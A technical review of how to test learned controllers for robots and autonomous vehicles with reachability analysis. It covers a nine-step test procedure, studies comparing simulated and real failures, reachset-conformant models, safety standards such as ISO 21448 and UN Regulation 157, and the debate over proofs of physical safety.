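| 1. Scope | Writes the failure set as l(x) ≤ 0 and lists the operating conditions | The formula for l, the horizon, the permitted sites, weather and hours |
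| 2. State | Chooses variables that predict the motion, including any memory in the controller | The variables, their ranges and known omissions |
| 3. Sampling | Runs the controller at each sampled state | Software version, images, commands and spacing |
| 4. Tube | Computes the states from which this controller fails | Solver settings, disturbance bounds and a comparison with a finer grid |
| 5. Rollouts | Simulates runs from both sides of the tube's boundary | Every run, including failures that the tube missed |
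| 6. Subtraction | Removes the states from which no controller could stay safe | Both tubes, and a successful escape for each failure called avoidable |
| 7. Causes | Groups the failures, changes one feature at a time and reruns them | The change that removed each failure, and the failures nobody could explain |
| 8. Repair | Retrains the network, changes the controller or narrows the operating conditions | The change and all the data behind it |
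| 9. Repeat | Computes new tubes for conditions that played no part in the repair | The new conditions and any new failures |

The team should complete step 1 before it sees any results. If it later moves the failure line for a taxiing aircraft from 1.5 m to 10 m, the tube shrinks even though the aircraft drives no better.

The value function in step 2 assumes that a run passing through a state has the same future as a run starting there. A tester can check this assumption with little effort. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related property called *determinacy*, which means that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one state should also complete it from every state along the way. They tested eight open autopilots for determinacy and for *rationality*, which means that an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier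 ones. Most did not satisfy these properties.

To check for determinacy, a tester can stop a simulated run halfway, restart the software in the same state and compare the two endings. If they differ by more than the simulator's usual variation, the state is missing something, such as a stored plan. If the software isn't rational, the tester can't run only the hardest survivable starts and assume that the software handles the rest, so the tube has to cover the easy states too.

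Step 3 has to use the version of the controller that will run on the robot. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, includes a practitioner's warning that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for a vehicle's small computer. Running the original and converted versions on the stored images shows where their commands differ, without rendering the images again.

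### How many simulated failures recur

The steps so far can all be done in a simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) also used a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. They built a digital copy of a test site in California and simulated 1,294 versions of one scene, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. In about 2 per cent of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

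They then repeated seven versions on the real site with a dummy on a motorised platform. The two versions that had failed in simulation produced five unsafe runs out of eight, including one collision, while the five that had passed produced one unsafe run out of 15.

Habeeb and colleagues cite these track-test figures, but the first, 62.5 per cent, is very imprecise. Even if the eight runs were independent, five failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 92 per cent. The distances also varied widely. In one version, the car kept 5.85 m away in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. In another, which Fremont and colleagues had chosen because all the neighbouring versions were safe too, it came within 29 cm of the limit.

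Track tests take too many people and too much time to replace the simulated ones. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for about 25 runs. If all 25 were safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 11 per cent under Lin and Bansal's formula. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 safe runs, or 120 such days.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) reports a larger number of comparisons between real and simulated runs, for a small rover that a neural network steers by camera. The researchers searched for patches of noise that change the network's steering while covering few pixels. They tried 60 of these patches on the real rover and compared each result with two simulated runs, for a total of 120 comparisons.

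| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Patterns that made the rover fail in simulation almost always made the real rover fail too. This partly reflects how often the real rover failed, since a simulator that predicted failure every time would have been right in 86 of the 120 comparisons, or 72 per cent. Success in simulation was weak evidence that the real rover would succeed, because nearly half of the patterns the rover handled in simulation made the real one fail. However, some of these 28 missed failures may be due to the real track's tighter turns and not to errors in the simulated images or physics.

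*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares tests that use the same course but differ in how much of the test is real. The tests used a small car with two kinds of driving software. One is a camera network that steers directly, and the other finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. In *mixed reality*, the real car drives a real track, but a program draws virtual obstacles into its sensor data. The table shows failed runs.

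| Software and course | Real test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation produced failures of the camera network on the hard course that did not occur on the real car. It also missed real failures of the depth-sensor software on the same course and of the camera network in the new room. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs of the hard course, so the failures came from perception. The camera network was trained on real images, which may be why it failed on simulated ones. TaxiNet was trained on simulated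 images, so its tester should worry more that it will perform better in the simulator than in reality.

The samples are small, but the mixed-reality results matched those of the real test in every row. Mixed reality also suits a reachability test well because a tester can place a real robot in a state from the tube and draw the obstacle or misleading marking into its camera feed without risking a collision.

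Robot arms provide the closest numerical match between simulation and hardware. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes to an object's shape that make a trained controller fail. The team 3D-printed two altered plugs and had a real arm insert each one 40 times. Simulation had predicted success rates of 25 and 45 per cent, and the arm achieved 22.5 and 55 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the ordinary plug. Retraining a controller in simulation for each altered plug raised the arm's success rates with them to 90 and 82.5 per cent. But the team tested each retrained controller only on the ordinary plug and the altered plug it had trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle a third shape, which Step 9 is meant to test.

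Some failures found in simulation are never tested on the real robot because doing so is too dangerous or impractical. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) simulated 11,160 drone flights and found eight genuine faults. Most were in switching between flight modes, and none involved a learned component. The team repeated the tests for six of the faults on a real drone, but left out one because they couldn't control GPS conditions outdoors and another because it might have crashed the drone.

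A simulator can also miss faults that occur on the real robot. *HIFuzz* (2023) mentions a drone fault that appeared in about one real take-off in seven and never in the simulator. Ten real take-offs would miss a fault that common about 20% of the time, and twenty would miss it about 5% of the time.

An easier way to filter failures is to repeat each one in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a test that accepts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This removes failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it also discards real failures that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce. A failure caused by a runway marking that only one simulator draws could be wrongly discarded this way. The test also doesn't account for effects that all three simulators leave out.

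Much of the research on the gap between simulation and reality doesn't measure whether the gap changes test results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. It found that 94 per cent reported some kind of validation, but only 61 studies measured more than one relevant aspect, such as sensor data, vehicle motion, driving behaviour or safety outcomes. A simulator can produce more realistic images without getting better at predicting which runs will fail.

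### Checking that the model contains the machine

Replaying failures tests the simulator on a handful of runs. A conformance check also uses ordinary recordings, and tests whether the model used to compute the reachable tube allows for all the robot's recorded behavior.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the main version of this idea, which Althoff and Dolan introduced in 2012. A model is *reachset conformant* if, at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. To build one, engineers start with an ordinary model, add uncertain inputs and look for the smallest uncertainty that still covers the data:

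minimise Σ size(Y_k), subject to y_k ∈ Y_k for every recorded run and time step k.

Here Y_k is the model's reachable set at step k, and y_k is the measurement.

In the braking example from the Background, the model assumes full braking of exactly 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 40 m from 20 m/s. If the real car stops in anything from 38.5 to 43 m, a model with braking between 4.65 and 5.2 m/s² covers all these stops, and the distance at which a collision becomes unavoidable in the worst case grows from 40 to 43 m. If the car then needs 47 m on a wet road, that measurement falls outside the model's reachable set, and the tester has to widen the braking range again or exclude wet roads from the operating conditions.

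According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have and can't prove it in general. A model's reachable sets can contain all the data used to build it and still miss a new measurement, so engineers should hold back some recordings and count how many fall outside the sets.

Reachset conformance is also the weakest of the three relations that *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares. It applies to each moment separately. The model may allow a drone to be left of a tree at one second and right of it at two seconds, without containing any single flight that does both. Reachset conformance is enough to show that the drone avoids a failure set, because the sets cover every position at each moment, but not that it meets a requirement linking two moments, such as returning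 to the centreline within five seconds of leaving it.

Lützow and colleagues' main new result is that if engineers fit a conformant model to each part of a system, then connect the models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, the combined model is conformant too. For a vehicle with five parts, each available in four versions, engineers therefore need only 20 models to cover all 4⁵ = 1,024 possible configurations. They demonstrate the method on a car brake system on a test bench, including a hydraulic unit whose internal workings they treat as unknown. When a part changes, engineers can immediately increase the uncertainty in its model, then reduce it after new measurements.

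The statistical guarantee also carries over, but it can't be better than the data for each part. If engineers measured the brake with gentle commands and the finished car brakes in sharp bursts, the recordings don't represent what the brake will do in use.

A tester can also bound the model's error directly and pass the bound to the HJ solver as a disturbance. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a network to give such a bound for every state and action. The bound covers the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, but not the difference between the simulator and the machine. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound that holds with a stated probability. This bound limits only the error in the average next state, so a tester would need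 to add an allowance for random variation around that average.

These methods work best for motion, which instruments can measure. For a camera network, the tester also needs the true position for each real image to measure the network's error. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) addresses a case in which engineers have reliable labels only for synthetic pictures of a spacecraft and expect the network to make larger errors on real ones. A bound calibrated on the synthetic pictures would then be too small to give its stated coverage in orbit. An aircraft on a runway is easier to test, because a survey-grade GPS receiver can record its true position while the camera runs. A few days of ordinary taxiing at an airport with such a receiver would show whether the perception bound used for the tube holds there.

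### What rules and standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for road vehicles, covers components that break, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example because a network misreads a marking. As Zhao and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 divides driving situations into known and unknown, safe and unsafe, and aims to reduce both kinds of unsafe situation. A reachable tube can reveal many unknown unsafe situations, but only those that its state variables and operating conditions describe. For example, if the model has no variable for fog, failures in fog remain unknown.

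UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021 for automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Like Germany's rule on unavoidable harm, this makes the feasible region relevant to approval. However, under the UN guidance, a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it, and such a driver takes time to react. With a reaction time of one second, the car from the Background needs 60 m instead of 40 m. A tester applying this rule should subtract the tube computed for a driver with that delay, and separately report collisions between 40 and 60 m as ones that a faster system could have avoided.

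UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case* (a structured argument backed by evidence) and largely lets the developer choose the methods. The records from the nine steps could form part of this safety case. EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks applicants in its 2024 guidance on machine learning to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. For TaxiNet, steps 1 and 3 would supply some of that evidence.

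It is less clear how much testing is enough. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues criticised existing regulation for requiring checks of only "a number of scenarios that are critical". They suggest dividing the operating conditions into small units and reporting the share in which the vehicle has proved safe. Some units will contain situations that no vehicle could survive, and the developer would have to confirm these separately. The best controller's tube is a natural way to confirm them.

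*Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of scenarios a developer must sample to support a claim about such conditions with a chosen confidence. The method needs no equation for the vehicle and tolerates abrupt changes in its behaviour, which an HJ solver would handle poorly. It is the better choice when the tested software is a complete black box with many state variables.

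In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, formal methods do well on coverage, tracing liability and the cost of retesting after a change. They do worst on realism, and industry used them less than sampled scenarios. It was still an open question whether every software update requires a full retest. Reachability testing avoids repeating some of the work, because the images at the grid states don't depend on the network. A tester can keep those images, run the updated network on them and solve for the new tube.

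### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for more than tests. It argues that society already holds safety-critical infrastructure to high standards, and that AI systems with comparable risks should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. That evidence would consist of a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification in that model.

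HJ reachability has the same parts on a small scale, with the dynamics as the world model, l as the specification and the solver as the checker. Robots are therefore a good place to test the main objection, that a proof holds only in the model and nobody can model the physical world well enough for the proof to matter.

The objection is weakest for a vehicle's own motion. Fremont and colleagues attributed one of their six unsafe track runs to perception, one to predicting the pedestrian, four to planning, and none to a wrong model of how the car moves. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests on the hard course, the simulated and real paths differed by 0.25 m when the software was given true obstacle positions, compared with 1.37 m when it had to find the obstacles itself.

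Even here, engineers have to measure how the real robot moves. In the same simulator, the small car's left turns had a radius 45 per cent smaller than the real car's, while its right turns were much closer to the real ones. A proof based on that simulator could have guaranteed a left turn that the car couldn't make. A handful of recorded turns revealed the error, and a conformant model would have had to account for it.

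The objection is much stronger for perception, because the substitutes for a camera model cover only the images a generator can make or the errors someone has measured. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator, though it copied the site in detail, was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) add in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that most methods for verifying neural networks can't handle networks as large as the ones in deployed systems, some of which have billions of parameters.

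Musau and colleagues avoid that difficulty by not verifying the network. On a one-tenth-scale racing car, a program repeatedly computes the set of positions the car could reach if it followed the network's latest command. If that set touches an obstacle, a simpler safety controller takes over. The argument for safety then depends on the car's physics and the safety controller, so the network can be any size. The argument also depends on other cars keeping their speed and direction for a short time. If an opponent swerves, the proof no longer applies. Allowing for every possible swerve would restore the proof but cause many false alarms in traffic.

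Researchers still disagreed widely in 2025 and 2026 about what a stress test can show before deployment. Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots are impossible with the current state of the art. They blame the design of the autopilots as well as the test methods, and recommend building future autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. Lützow and colleagues write that safety properties established on a conformant model transfer to the real system. These positions are partly compatible because Li and colleagues consider complete autopilots in traffic, while Lützow and colleagues' example is a brake system on a test bench, and their guarantee is statistical.

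A proof can still be useful when the model leaves out part of the world, because it leaves less to test. The braking car's perception contract requires detection by 45 m, which is still sufficient with the longer 43 m stopping distance. The team then only has to test whether the detector responds in time under the permitted conditions, which a more rigorous proof of the braking calculation could not establish.
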